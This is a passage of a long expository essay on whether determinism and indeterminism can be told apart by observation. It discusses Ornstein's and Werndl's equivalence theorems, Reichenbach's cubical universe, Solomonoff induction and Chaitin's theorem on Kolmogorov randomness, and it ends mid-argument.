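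Ornstein and his colleague Benjamin Weiss gave the exact version in 1991. For any small number ε, there is a chance process whose possible paths pair off one to one with the ball's possible paths and have the same probabilities. At each moment, paired paths lie within a distance ε of each other, except in a set of cases with total probability below ε. Mathematicians call this relation *ε-congruence*. If no instrument can separate points closer than ε, and we ignore events less probable than ε, the two processes look alike. Belanger (2013), in *On two mathematical definitions of observational equivalence*, quotes Ornstein and Weiss's comment that they were "comparing, in a strong sense, Newton's laws and coin flipping". They suggested, without elaborating, that this might remove a philosophical distinction.

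Suppes also used the theorem to rework an argument of Immanuel Kant's. In the third antinomy of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, the thesis is that not all causes come from the laws of nature, because some act freely. The antithesis is that there is no freedom and everything happens by those laws. Kant held that an empirically minded philosopher must reject free causes. In Suppes's version, experience supports both sides equally. He calls determinism "transcendental" because choosing between them means going beyond experience.

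He admits that Kant used the word somewhat differently, and that Kant would not have liked the idea that all possible data could support contradictory theories equally. Another difference is that Kant's thesis concerns freedom, while the alternative to determinism in Ornstein's theorem is chance, and a ball that moves at random is no freer than one whose path is determined.

Suppes thought the case for probabilistic theories of clouds and nerve cells was very strong in practice, because nobody can produce detailed deterministic theories that work. He took this as a fact about current science that leaves open whether nature itself is deterministic. To get from billiards to a general conclusion, he conjectured that something like Ornstein's result holds for most physical processes above a certain level of complexity. His general conclusion depends heavily on this conjecture, which remains unproven.

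### Werndl's more careful results

Werndl's model of the temperature in London shows how such a match works in detail. The deterministic formula, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used in 1964 as a very simple model of climate, is

T(m) = 4m(1 − m/30)

where m is today's temperature, between 0 and 30 degrees, and T(m) is tomorrow's. From 9.42 degrees it gives 25.8, 14.3, 29.9, 0.3, 1.0, 3.9, 13.6 and 29.7. (No Londoner would plan a week around it.)

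Werndl puts the boundaries between the thermometer's eight bands at about 1.1, 4.4, 9.3, 15, 20.7, 25.6 and 28.9 degrees, so the nine days above read 4, 7, 4, 8, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8. In the rival chance model the bands are all there is, and each has two equally probable successors:

| Band today | Possible bands tomorrow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 5 or 6 |
| 4 | 7 or 8 |
| 5 | 7 or 8 |
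| 6 | 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 3 or 4 |
| 8 | 1 or 2 |

This is a Markov process, a chance process in which only the present state affects the probabilities of the next.

The two models agree because the doubling map underlies the temperature formula. If we write the temperature as m = 30 sin²(πx), doubling x changes m exactly as the formula does. An even spread of x makes very high and very low temperatures more common than middling ones, so the outermost bands, each about one degree wide, are as probable as the middle ones, which are nearly six degrees wide. If a cruder thermometer showed only whether the temperature was above or below 15, its readings would behave like fair coin tosses.

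Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, proved that such matches are very common. Her result covers deterministic systems whose law preserves a probability distribution over the states and mixes them well enough that no set of states with a probability between 0 and 1 ever returns exactly to itself after a fixed number of steps. If an observer divides the states of such a system into any finite number of observable values, however fine, at least one value will have two or more possible successors, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

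Deterministic motion can look like chance even when it is not chaotic. Suppose a point moves round a circle by the same amount at every step, say √2 − 1 of a full turn (about 0.414). This motion is not chaotic, because nearby points stay close together forever. Yet an observer who sees only which half of the circle the point is in finds that it stays in the same half about 17 per cent of the time and changes halves about 83 per cent of the time. Werndl uses rotations like this against Suppes and others, who had tied the choice between deterministic and chance descriptions to chaotic motion. But the example also shows how little her theorem requires of a chance process. The probabilities here come from ignoring the past, since an observer with a long record of halves can work out where the point must be and predict the next half almost without fail.

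For some systems the match is much stronger. Mathematicians have proved that billiards with convex obstacles, some collections of colliding hard balls and the temperature formula are Bernoulli systems. The possible histories of a Bernoulli system correspond one to one, with the same probabilities, to the possible histories of a repeatedly thrown die, which may be biased. Mathematicians conjecture, but have not proved, that many other systems are Bernoulli. Werndl proved that for any Bernoulli system and any degree of precision, some Markov process gives the same predictions.

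Her example is the baker's map, a reversible relative of the doubling map. The doubling map cannot run backwards, since 0.2 and 0.7 both lead to 0.4. The baker's map stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the right half on the left. In binary, each digit that leaves the horizontal coordinate becomes the first digit of the vertical one, so no information is lost. Dividing the square into 1,024 columns and 1,024 rows gives about a million cells. A chance model moves a point from cell to cell, with two equally probable successors for each cell. The model's point and the true point can always stay within one cell diagonal of each other, or about 0.0014 of the side of the square. Using more rows and columns gives a closer match.

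Independent tosses cannot achieve this at every level of precision. In any realistic system, nearby states have nearby successors, so a sufficiently precise observation of the present always gives some information about what comes next. The Markov result also does not extend to every deterministic system, because only Bernoulli systems have such matches. Werndl notes that smooth Newtonian systems typically have both stable and unstable regions, and the theorem does not cover the regular motion in the stable ones.

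### Turning chance into determinism

A construction in the other direction gives a deterministic description of any stochastic process. If someone tosses a coin once a second forever, we can define the "state" of the world as the complete list of results, past and future, with a marker at the present one. The only law is that the marker moves one place along the list every second. The state and the law together fix everything, but an observer who sees only the marked result sees exactly what the coin would have shown.

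Werndl calls this a cheat because the states encode the outcomes that the law is supposed to produce. As far as she knows, nobody knows whether every stochastic process has a deterministic counterpart without such a trick. Suppes (1999) describes a finite version in *The Noninvariance of Deterministic Causal Models*. He takes three results with two possible values each and introduces a hidden quantity with eight values, one for each combination, that determines all three results. He grants that this quantity has no physical content.

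The construction proves that statistics about outcomes can never refute determinism if any state is allowed, since a determinist can always put the outcomes into the state. But a determinist could do this whatever the outcomes were, so the fact that it works is no reason to believe in the hidden list. Such a model predicts the coin's results as well as the chance model does only because someone copied its probabilities from the chance model.

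### Equivalent on paper

Christopher Belanger argued that the formal definitions do not capture what an experimenter would mean by "the same observations". Werndl's 2009 definition requires, roughly, that the histories of the two models form the same set and correspond one to one with the same probabilities. Belanger imagines a deterministic model that gives result A 10 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent, and a chance model with those percentages reversed. The models satisfy the definition because they use the same possible sequences and a probability-preserving correspondence exists between them, yet anyone could quickly tell them apart.

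We can repair this by requiring that each sequence correspond to itself. ε-congruence is harder to repair. It limits how often two paths may be far apart, but not when. In Belanger's example, the points of one system move steadily across a square from left to right. In the other, they do the same but make a sharp detour at the same places on every crossing. The systems are ε-congruent as long as the detours take up a small enough share of the time, however large and regular they are. He compares the systems to two recordings of faint hiss, one of which also contains a ticking clock.

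That example shows that the definition alone is not enough, but the main results seem to survive it. Both of its systems are deterministic, so it does not show that billiards differ detectably from their chance counterparts. Werndl accepts that the definition is insufficient and adds the requirement that exceptional cases look like random noise. She also points out that the chaotic systems in the theorems cannot differ from their partners at regular intervals. For some of them, including the temperature formula, a match exists with no exceptional cases.

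Belanger's more general point also holds. No theorem determines which observation function (the division of states into observable values) is right for a given experiment. That depends on beliefs about the instrument and what it measures. For example, a great many models would be equivalent under an observation function that assigned the number 6 to every state.

### Looking more closely

The most direct objection to Suppes comes from the philosopher John Winnie. For any given precision there is a Markov process that matches the billiard ball. When instruments improve, that process fails and a finer one has to replace it, while the deterministic model stays as it was. In symbols, the theorem has the form

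for every ε there is a process P that matches within ε

and Suppes's conclusion seems to need

there is a process P that matches within every ε

The second statement does not follow, and it is false for these systems if P must be a chance process. A single process that matched the baker's map at every precision would have to give each exact position only one successor, which would make it deterministic.

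The hopping model with a million cells has nothing between the cells to find. Measurements would refute that model if they located the point within a cell and showed that the left parts of cells always led to one successor and the right parts to the other. Christian Wüthrich has argued similarly, and Werndl thinks better thermometers could decide between the two London models for the same reason. She was less convinced in 2009, when she objected to Winnie that chance might operate at a scale too small for anyone to observe.

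That earlier worry still has some force. At any date, people will have reached only some finite precision, and a believer in chance can always propose cells slightly smaller than the best instrument can detect, so no single observation ends the dispute. But someone who has had to shrink the cells twenty times, always to a size just too small to detect and always with a model copied from the deterministic one, has less reason to expect the next size to be the last. The finer-observation argument shows that evidence could accumulate, which is enough to reject the claim that no observation could ever favour either side.

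It also weakens Suppes's comparison with motion. A passenger sitting in a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform. Newtonian mechanics treats the two descriptions as equally good, so being at rest is not an absolute fact. Suppes thinks that being deterministic is similarly a feature of some descriptions of the billiard ball and not of others that are just as good. But better measurements could distinguish the rolling ball from any particular hopping one, whereas in Newtonian mechanics they could not distinguish rest from steady motion.

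Suppes expected critics to say that measurement errors are a matter for engineers and have no place in an argument about mechanics. He answered that Laplace and Gauss developed the theory of errors as part of astronomy, and that variability in measurement reflects a variability in nature that nobody can eliminate. That second claim would block Winnie's argument, since there might then be no finer states to find. But this claim about the world is not part of the theorem.

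### From billiards to the universe

Finer observation aside, the theorems concern particular mathematical models, such as a frictionless ball with perfectly elastic bounces or a formula for temperature, each isolated from everything else. A real ball rolls across felt and through air, and all three are made of atoms. Whether the ball's motion is ultimately deterministic depends on what the atoms do, and Suppes acknowledges that Ornstein's theorem does not cover quantum phenomena. For those, he argues instead that physicists can add either deterministic or indeterministic hidden variables to quantum mechanics.

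A match for each part of the world would not guarantee a match for the whole, either. Someone could have a good chance model for each of two billiard tables and still get the connections between them wrong, for instance if the same shove had set both balls moving.

The theorems also compare two models of a system that someone observes without interfering. But physicists change the ball's speed, move the obstacle, and ask whether the same law describes pendulums and planets. Werndl thinks this wider evidence can favour one model even when no one can observe the system more precisely.

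An equivalence between two models holds only for the observations it covers. The theorems disprove the common assumption that irregular data reveal chance and regular laws produce regular data, but they do not show that everything we could learn is ambiguous in the same way.

### Digits that do not exist yet

Winnie assumes that a ball has an exact position, which better instruments can measure more closely. The physicists Flavio Del Santo and Nicolas Gisin deny this. In *Physics without Determinism* (2019), they trace the determinism of classical physics to what they call the principle of infinite precision. This is the assumption that every physical quantity has an exact value with infinitely many digits, and that we can learn as many of those digits as we like. They object that a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information, while a typical real number contains an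 infinite amount.

They consider several replacements for real numbers. Cutting every number off after a fixed number of digits would make the cut depend on the choice of units. Using only fractions would rule out a perfect square with sides of length 1, because its diagonal is √2. It would also not remove determinism, because all the digits of a fraction are already fixed. They prefer what they call finite information quantities, in which only a limited number of digits have definite values at any moment. The later digits have only probabilities and become definite by chance over time.

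If only the first twenty binary digits of the starting number in the doubling map are definite, they fix the first twenty entries in the record of lefts and rights, but the twenty-first depends on a digit that does not exist yet. The same rule now produces entries that are truly random, like coin tosses, once the definite digits run out. A pendulum remains just as predictable as before, because its motion hardly depends on digits that far along.

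Del Santo and Gisin intend their version of classical physics to make the same predictions as the usual one, and they say that science can neither confirm nor disprove indeterminism. Their proposal is harder to answer than Suppes's hopping ball. A better instrument would always find another digit, just as a determinist expects, but that digit might have become definite only shortly before the measurement or during it. So a long history of increasingly precise measurements would not count against this kind of chance the way it counts against a fixed set of cells.

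Del Santo and Gisin's view requires some process that makes the digits definite, but does not explain it. They concede that this leaves them with a classical version of the quantum measurement problem, the question of how a measurement comes to have one definite result. Their argument from information can also be challenged, because a limit on how much information anyone can store in a region and read out again is not obviously a limit on how exact a position can be. The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2 without having to store the digits of that number. Determinism is also a thesis about which futures the present allows, and it does not require anything to hold a record of the present.

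This leaves two readings of classical physics with the same equations and predictions. If the information argument fails, nothing in classical physics requires us to give up exact values. But the success of classical physics does not show that exact values exist, because that success has never depended on more than a finite number of digits.

### A choice of description

In *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, Nolland (2025) draws a different lesson from the same theorems. Nolland asks what the models have in common rather than which one is true, and proposes that we believe in the common features first. Under this "model-invariance" criterion, a feature of our theories deserves belief, within a given range of observations, if observation supports it, every model that fits those observations preserves it, and we can identify it without relying on claims that only some of the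 models make.

For the doubling map, the deterministic and chance models share the same set of possible left-right records, with the same probabilities. They differ in where the information that selects one record comes from. In the deterministic model, the exact starting number contains all of it, while in the chance model it arrives one toss at a time. Neither model explains why this record occurred rather than another equally probable one, since the determinist has no explanation for the starting number.

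Nolland also shows how the same information can be attributed either to the number's exact position or to memory in a chance process. Divide the interval at 1/3 into parts A and B. If the number is now in B and was in A one step earlier, the probability that it goes to A next is 1/2. If it was in B one step earlier, the probability is 1/6. A determinist would say that the earlier step indicates where in B the number now lies. Someone who does not believe in exact positions can treat the same fact as memory in the chance process, with the next step depending on the past as well as the present.

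Nolland compares the choice between the two accounts to gauge freedom in physics, where different mathematical descriptions represent the same physical situation. Nolland acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Two gauge descriptions are usually thought to agree on everything physical, whereas exact starting numbers and irreducible tosses are rival accounts of the world. Better measurements may also rule out some of the models, leaving the rest with more in common. Nolland accepts that there may be a fact about whether the world is deterministic, and recommends staying agnostic about the answer and about whether the distinction reflects anything fundamental.

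Agnosticism about the answer is reasonable wherever the surviving models fit the data equally well. Doubting that there is a distinction at all needs more support than the criterion gives. A deterministic model is always available if we admit constructions like the infinite list of coin results, which Nolland cites for this purpose. Neither determinism nor chance will then be part of what all the models share, whatever anyone observes, so their failure to meet the criterion is little evidence about either. Nolland allows simplicity and fit with wider theory to favour one model over another, but counts any belief that rests on them as more provisional than belief in what all the models share.

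## The view that it is a real question with better and worse answers

Realists about this question hold that either determinism or indeterminism is true, and that people can have good reason to favour one without testing it directly. Nobody watched the Moon form, for example, yet some accounts of how it formed are much better than others. But those accounts usually make different predictions about the Moon's rocks. When two theories predict exactly the same observations, no observation can favour one over the other, and it is harder to say what could count as a good reason to prefer either.

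### Birds that nobody can see

In 1938 Hans Reichenbach described a world in which all of humanity lives inside a huge cube with walls of translucent white cloth. Birds fly outside, and the sun casts their shadows on the ceiling. A friendly ghost has set up mirrors that cast a second shadow of each bird on a side wall. Repulsive forces keep people away from the walls, so nobody can cut a hole and look out.

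At first the inhabitants take the dark spots to be part of the walls. Then a local Copernicus studies them through a telescope and finds that they come in pairs. A short-necked spot on the ceiling has a short-necked partner on the side wall. When one wags its tail, so does the other, and when one loses its tail in a fight, its partner does too, at the same moment. Copernicus concludes that a single animal outside the cube produces both spots in each pair.

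Suppose each spot wags its tail in one minute out of ten. If the two spots moved independently, they would agree in 82 per cent of minutes (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), and the chance of their agreeing for 100 minutes in a row would be about one in 400 million. If they are shadows of one bird, agreement is almost certain. The inhabitants therefore have strong evidence against coincidence without having seen a bird.

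The positivists in the cube can improve on coincidence by proposing a law of nature that links the two spots in each pair directly, with nothing outside the cube. This theory predicts everything the bird theory predicts, so they conclude that the two mean the same thing. Reichenbach thought the bird theory was still more probable. Whenever the inhabitants have traced matching shadows inside the cube, he reasoned, they have found a single object casting both, so there is probably one here too.

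Sober (2011), in *Reichenbach's cubical universe and the problem of the external world*, argues that Reichenbach uses likelihoods to reject coincidence but prior probabilities to reject the idea that the spots are linked. Sober thinks that newer work on causation, which studies the effects of interventions, can strengthen the second argument.

Reichenbach's inference also assumes that the world outside the cube works like the world inside it. That is a reasonable starting assumption, but it can mislead. In quantum experiments, pairs of particles have behaved in matching ways that are very hard to explain by an ordinary common cause.

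Reichenbach denied that looking through a hole would be a fundamentally different kind of test. Someone who cut a hole and saw birds could still say that the birds were images made by light bending back from the spots. Seeing them would make the bird theory more probable but would not prove it. If he was right, direct and indirect evidence differ only in strength.

No observation within some class will change the odds between a deterministic model and its stochastic copy, just as with the bird theory and the theory of linked spots. But the odds need not have been even to begin with, so a reasonable person may still favour one model. This leaves the problem of what could justify uneven starting odds.

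### Past the cosmic horizon

Laws that people have tested elsewhere may give grounds for judging a claim that cannot itself be tested. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a spaceship that travels so far that the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from it ever reaching us. He holds that the ship continues to exist after it crosses this horizon, although nobody can test this. He contrasts this with the claim that the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003, which he considers meaningful but false, even though nobody will ever be able to test it either.

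On Yudkowsky's account, we don't need a separate reason to believe in the distant ship. We believe certain laws because they are the simplest ones that fit a great many experiments, and those laws imply that the ship carries on. If laws L imply a claim C, then

P(C) ≥ P(L)

so anyone who is 95 per cent confident in the laws should be at least 95 per cent confident about the ship. The laws give no such support to the claim that the ship hit a speck of dust an hour after crossing the horizon, because they do not imply it.

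A critic could propose that the usual laws hold everywhere within our horizon and that things vanish when they cross it. Every observation anyone on Earth will ever make is as probable under this proposal as under the usual laws alone, so the likelihood ratio is again 1. Yudkowsky rejects the proposal because it adds a law about vanishing that does not help predict what we see. This seems right, but it relies on a preference for simplicity, since the observations alone do not favour either view.

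Determinism could be an implied claim of the same kind. If the best-supported laws are deterministic, anyone who accepts them should believe that the past fixed exactly how a certain wave broke on an empty beach a million years ago, even though nobody could have predicted it in detail and no trace of it remains. If the best-supported laws include chance, the same reasoning supports indeterminism. In either case, if we have good reasons to accept a particular set of laws, we can have a reasonable view about determinism without testing it separately.

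### Evidence from elsewhere

In 1991 the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that evidence can support one theory more than another even when both have the same observable consequences. Werndl illustrates this with Galileo's theory of how bodies move on Earth and Kepler's theory of how planets move. Galileo's theory implies nothing about planets, but it follows from Newton's mechanics, which covers planets too. Observations of planets therefore support Newton's mechanics and, through it, Galileo's theory. A rival that predicted the same motions on Earth but didn't follow from a wider theory would get no support from those observations.

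Werndl, in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, applies this argument to two hard balls bouncing in a box. Newton's mechanics gives a deterministic model of the balls, and a stochastic model can match its observable results by grouping the balls' possible states into cells too small for any instrument to distinguish. Only the deterministic model belongs to a theory that also works for many other systems, so she concludes that the evidence favours it. Unlike Winnie's, this argument does not depend on measuring the balls more and more finely.

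Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident in Newton's mechanics for objects of this size. If it is true, the deterministic model of the balls is correct. If it is false, suppose the two models are equally probable. The deterministic model then has a probability of 75 per cent and the stochastic one 25 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1. If experiments with pendulums and projectiles then raise confidence in Newton's mechanics to 99 per cent, the probability of the deterministic model rises to 99.5 per cent and the odds to 199 to 1, without any new observations of the balls.

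Samir Okasha objected that Laudan and Leplin's idea of indirect evidence lets any statement support any other. "The kettle is boiling" and "there is life on Mars" both follow from the single statement that the kettle is boiling and there is life on Mars. If following from a common statement were enough for one to support the other, a boiling kettle would be evidence of life on Mars.

Werndl replies that a well-confirmed theory must unify the two statements, not merely conjoin them. This rules out the example, but it requires a way to tell a unified theory from a list of claims. In terms of probability, the test is whether success in one area makes the theory's claims in the other more credible. Most people think that Newton's mechanics passes this test and the sentence about the kettle fails it, but they had to judge beforehand which claims were likely to be true or false together.

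Indirect evidence can also favour chance. Werndl considers a stochastic model in statistical mechanics, which describes how the temperature and pressure of a gas change, and a deterministic model that reproduces its predictions. If the stochastic model follows from a well-confirmed theory and the deterministic one does not, the stochastic model has more support. This would not show that the world is indeterministic, because a gas might be stochastic at the level of temperature and pressure but deterministic at the level of particles.

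Werndl's main paper on the subject, *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models*, focuses on Newtonian models that get support from other Newtonian models with similar assumptions. In these cases people agree on the wider theory. But Newton's mechanics fails for atoms, and physicists disagree about how to understand the quantum theory that replaced it. Nolland points out that quantum mechanics has both fully deterministic and fully stochastic formulations.

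Suppose someone gives 20 per cent credence to a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, 30 per cent to a stochastic version with the same predictions, and the rest to other theories. If an experiment rules out the other theories, the two versions rise to 40 and 60 per cent, but the odds between them are still 2 to 3. Further successes for quantum mechanics will not change those odds. Indirect evidence could help only if one version followed from a wider theory that was well supported and not itself in dispute, and the other version did not.

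### Counting bits

Several of these arguments rely on simplicity, which can be made exact by counting binary digits, or bits. A theory's description of a record consists of a statement of the law and whatever else is needed to pick out that record from all those the law allows. If the law gives the record probability p, picking it out takes about log₂(1/p) bits. A common rule halves a description's prior probability for every extra bit.

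Suppose a record of 1,000 coin tosses looks fair. The law "each toss is heads with probability one half" is short, but it gives this particular record a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, so specifying the record takes 1,000 bits. A determinist can use the doubling map, whose law is also short, but it produces this record only from a starting number with the right first 1,000 binary digits. Writing those digits down also takes 1,000 bits, so neither theory gives a much shorter description of the record than the other.

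The tie also holds for a biased coin. If 700 of the 1,000 tosses are heads, a chance law with a 70 per cent probability of heads needs only about 881 bits to pick out the record. A similar deterministic map, with its interval divided at 0.7 instead of 0.5, needs a starting number accurate to about 881 bits. The two figures match because the starting numbers that lead to the record occupy a share of the interval equal to the record's probability under the chance law.

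The first 1,000 binary digits of π look as patternless as coin tosses, and specifying them under a fair-coin law would take 1,000 bits. But a 70-character Python program can print them, and at 8 bits per character that program is 560 bits long.

| Record | Chance law | Deterministic law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fair-looking tosses | Short law + 1,000 bits | Short law + 1,000 bits of starting state |
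| 1,000 tosses with 700 heads | Short law + 881 bits | Short law + 881 bits of starting state |
| 1,000 binary digits of π | Short law + 1,000 bits | 560 bits in total |

Even if we ignore the length of the chance law, the program for π has a 440-bit advantage. If each bit halves the prior probability, this advantage amounts to a factor of about 10¹³².

Determinists sometimes say that only laws should count towards complexity, and this is partly right. Yudkowsky points out that a theory with a billion galaxies is no more complicated than a theory with one if the same equations cover them all. But he also counts starting conditions when a theory's success depends on their exact values. The deterministic account of the coin record depends on them in this way, because its law predicts no particular record without the digits of the starting number. If a determinist instead spreads probability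 evenly over the starting numbers, the record has a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, the same as with the coin.

The coin record might also have a short program that nobody has noticed, but this is improbable if the coin is fair. Fewer than one in a million records of 1,000 digits have a description shorter than 980 bits, because there are far fewer such descriptions than records. This does not prove that any particular record lacks a short description. The counts also depend on the language. Someone could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole record, but they would have to see the record first. A lead of two or three bits therefore means little, but a lead of 440 bits in an ordinary language is hard to dismiss.

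The π record strongly favours one specific theory of its source over another, but it is much weaker evidence about bare determinism. Suppose a source prints each digit of π correctly with probability 0.9999 and otherwise, by chance, prints a wrong digit. This indeterministic source would still print all 1,000 digits correctly about 90 per cent of the time. Describing the record using this source takes only about 0.14 bits more than using a perfect source, plus a few bits to state the error rate. Even a perfect printer of π could exist in a world where radium atoms decay by chance.

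So simplicity can favour a particular deterministic or stochastic theory by an enormous margin while saying little about whether anything, anywhere, happens by chance.

### Solomonoff induction

A theorem about prediction gives this tie a more general form. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method for predicting a sequence of binary digits. Take a universal computer, which can run any program, and feed it fair coin tosses as its input. The prior probability of a record x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

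M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

The sum covers the shortest stretches of input p, called programs, that make the output start with x. A program of n digits has probability 1/2ⁿ, so shorter programs add more to the sum. To predict the next digit, the method compares M for the record followed by 0 with M for the record followed by 1.

The computer is deterministic, and all the uncertainty is in its input. Leonid Levin later described a predictor that starts from chance instead. List every stochastic law that a computer can approximate in a certain way, give each law a positive weight, and average their probabilities:

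ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ × νᵢ(x)

Here νᵢ(x) is the probability that law i gives to the record x, and wᵢ is the law's weight. The list includes deterministic laws, each of which gives probability 1 to a single sequence.

A toy computer shows how the two are related. If its first input digit is 0, it copies the rest of its input to its output. If its input starts with 10, it prints zeros forever, and if its input starts with 11, it prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. With coin tosses as input, the output begins 00 with probability 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/8.

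The second method uses no computer and instead averages three laws: a fair coin with weight 1/2, all zeros with weight 1/4, and strict alternation with weight 1/4. The probability of 00 is again 3/8. After 00, both methods give a probability of 5/6 that the next digit is 0.

Mathematicians had long known that Solomonoff's and Levin's constructions agree up to constant factors. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that the two constructions define exactly the same class of predictors. Every input to a universal computer begins with a code that selects a machine, which receives the rest of the input. Grouping the programs by this code turns Solomonoff's sum into a weighted average of stochastic laws, as in the toy example. The paper also shows how to choose code lengths that reproduce any weights Levin's construction allows.

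There are two exceptions, neither of which concerns determinism. First, before any digit appears, Solomonoff's predictor gives the empty record probability 1, while Levin's average always gives it less, because some of the laws in the average have total probabilities below 1. Second, a broader class of predictors, called universally dominant, includes some that are not averages of Levin's kind. For each listed law, a universally dominant predictor gives every record at least a fixed fraction of the probability that law gives it, which guarantees that the predictor learns from evidence. Wood and colleagues construct one that gives the first digit exactly equal chances of being 0 or 1 and leaves no probability for the output stopping, whereas an average of Levin's kind always leaves some.

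The theorem also connects with the counting of bits. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the bound

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x)

where ρ is any of the listed laws and K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program for it. If the fair-coin law takes 10 bits to write down, M gives 1,000 fair-looking tosses a probability of at least 1/2¹⁰¹⁰. This is the two-part count in another form, with 10 bits for the law and 1,000 for the record.

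One ideal predictor can treat the world as a fixed program with unknown input, another can treat it as following an unknown stochastic law, and both can assign the same probability to every record. They can still distinguish the digits of π from coin tosses. After 1,000 digits of π, most of the weight goes to programs that need no further input, while after 1,000 coin tosses, most goes to programs that keep reading new input digits. But we cannot tell from the predictions whether those input digits were part of the world's starting state or arose by chance as they appeared.

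The result covers only laws that a computer can at least approximate, and nobody can compute M exactly. It also concerns only predictions, so two people who use the same M can still disagree about what the world is like, as the people in the cube did, and have other reasons for their views.

### If some, why not all?

Another argument for determinism starts with things that look random but follow fixed rules. In *Does Chance hide Necessity?*, Vervoort (2013) gives two examples. People describe eddies in rivers with probabilities, although the laws of fluid mechanics are deterministic, and the "random" numbers in computer simulations usually come from a deterministic formula. If some probabilities arise from deterministic processes, he asks why all of them couldn't, which would make the world simpler, with one kind of event instead of two. In *Probability theory as a physical theory points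 to superdeterminism*, Vervoort (2018) turns this into the hypothesis that every probability emerges from deterministic processes.

The examples show that we can have useful probabilities without chance. Showing that all systems are deterministic is much harder, because a single exception would make determinism false. Suppose scientists had examined 50 randomly chosen systems that we describe with probabilities, and found that all of them were deterministic. If we began by treating every possible share of deterministic systems as equally likely, the probability that the next system is also deterministic would be 51/52, or 98 per cent. But the probability that the next 1,000 are all deterministic would be only 51/1,051, or about 5 per cent.

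Vervoort's examples are also far from a random sample. Programmers designed their number generators to be deterministic. Rivers consist of molecules, and whether molecules behave deterministically is part of the dispute. Even if atomic events involved chance, their effects could average out enough for deterministic equations to describe a river very well. Those equations are therefore about as likely to succeed if the world involves chance as if it is deterministic.

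Both sides can argue that their view makes the world simpler. Vervoort himself remarks that a deterministic system is a special case of a probabilistic one, in which every probability is 0 or 1. An indeterminist can therefore also say that there is only one kind of event, since all events are probabilistic and some have a probability of 0 or 1. Like the doubling map, a deterministic world would still need a starting state detailed enough to produce everything that looks random.

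Vervoort finds further support in the central limit theorem. Roughly, the sum of many independent quantities, none of which dominates, follows a bell curve. He interprets the quantities as hidden causes, which would explain why bell curves are so common in nature. One of his examples has five variables that run through five values each in a completely regular order. If the values are 1 to 5, there are 3,125 combinations, of which 381 add up to 15 and only one adds up to 5. Plotting all the totals gives something close to a bell curve without any chance. But the theorem applies equally to the sum of many coin tosses whose results nothing fixes in advance, so a bell curve does not favour either determinism or chance.

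Vervoort also thinks that determinism answers the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's question of when we are entitled to treat two events as independent. Vervoort says they are independent if neither causes the other and they share no common cause, and that indeterminism offers no explanation. But indeterminists can give the same answer, since they also accept causes, including causes that only make an event more probable. Reichenbach, for example, held that a bird makes its shadow probable but not certain.

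Indeterminists may have an advantage in explaining why frequencies settle down as people repeat an experiment. If a coin has a fixed chance of one half and its tosses are independent, the share of heads will very probably approach one half. Under the doubling map, which is deterministic, the share of lefts also approaches one half from most starting numbers, but from 1/7 left comes up twice as often as right. A determinist therefore has to add an assumption about starting states. An indeterminist has to accept the fixed chance without further explanation, so the advantage is small. Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, still calls the question of why frequencies stabilise one of the most fascinating in philosophy.

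Vervoort grants that his arguments do not prove determinism. He thinks the only fundamental physical results against his hypothesis are Bell's theorem, which concerns measurements on pairs of particles, and some related theorems.

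## Whether a record of outcomes can show that they were random

Finding no pattern in a record of outcomes, however long, cannot show that they were random. The record may still have a pattern, and people cannot establish that it has none. The digits of π, for example, look like coin tosses, but a short program prints them. Even if people could establish that a record had no pattern, a deterministic world could have produced it.

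### Strings with no shorter description

Counting how often each digit occurs is not enough to detect a pattern. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (Landsman, 2020) gives the example of Champernowne's number, 0123456789101112131415…, which anyone can continue because it lists the whole numbers in order. In the long run, each digit makes up a tenth of it, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on for blocks of every length, as in throws of a fair ten-sided die.

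Mathematicians therefore define patterns in terms of programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. Switching to a different computer changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, because one computer can imitate the other with a translation program of fixed length. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, since the program has to contain little more than an instruction to print zeros and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. A string is *Kolmogorov random* if no program much shorter than the string prints it. Nearly all long strings are random in this sense, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings.

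Anyone who finds a short program that prints a string can prove that the string has a pattern by running the program. Proving that it has no pattern means ruling out every shorter program, and we cannot do this by trying them all. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones, so a program that is still running might yet print the string.

### Chaitin's theorem

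The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that cleverer reasoning will not remove this obstacle. His theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of fixed axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system includes basic arithmetic and proves only true statements, there is some number C such that it cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity greater than C, even though infinitely many strings do. The system can therefore prove only finitely many strings random, although most strings are.

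The proof resembles an old paradox about "the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words". That phrase has thirteen words, so it seems to describe the number in fewer than twenty. Chaitin replaced descriptions in English with programs. One such program checks every possible proof in the system, one after another, until it finds a proof that some string has a complexity greater than a million. It then prints that string and stops.

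Suppose this program takes 10,000 bits, plus a few dozen more to specify the number one million. If the system contained a proof of the required kind, the program would find it and print the string. But then a program of about 10,000 bits would have printed a string whose complexity is supposedly more than a million. The system would have proved something false, which we assumed it never does, so it contains no such proof. In general, if the search program has length p and writing down n takes |n| bits, the contradiction arises whenever

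n > p + |n|

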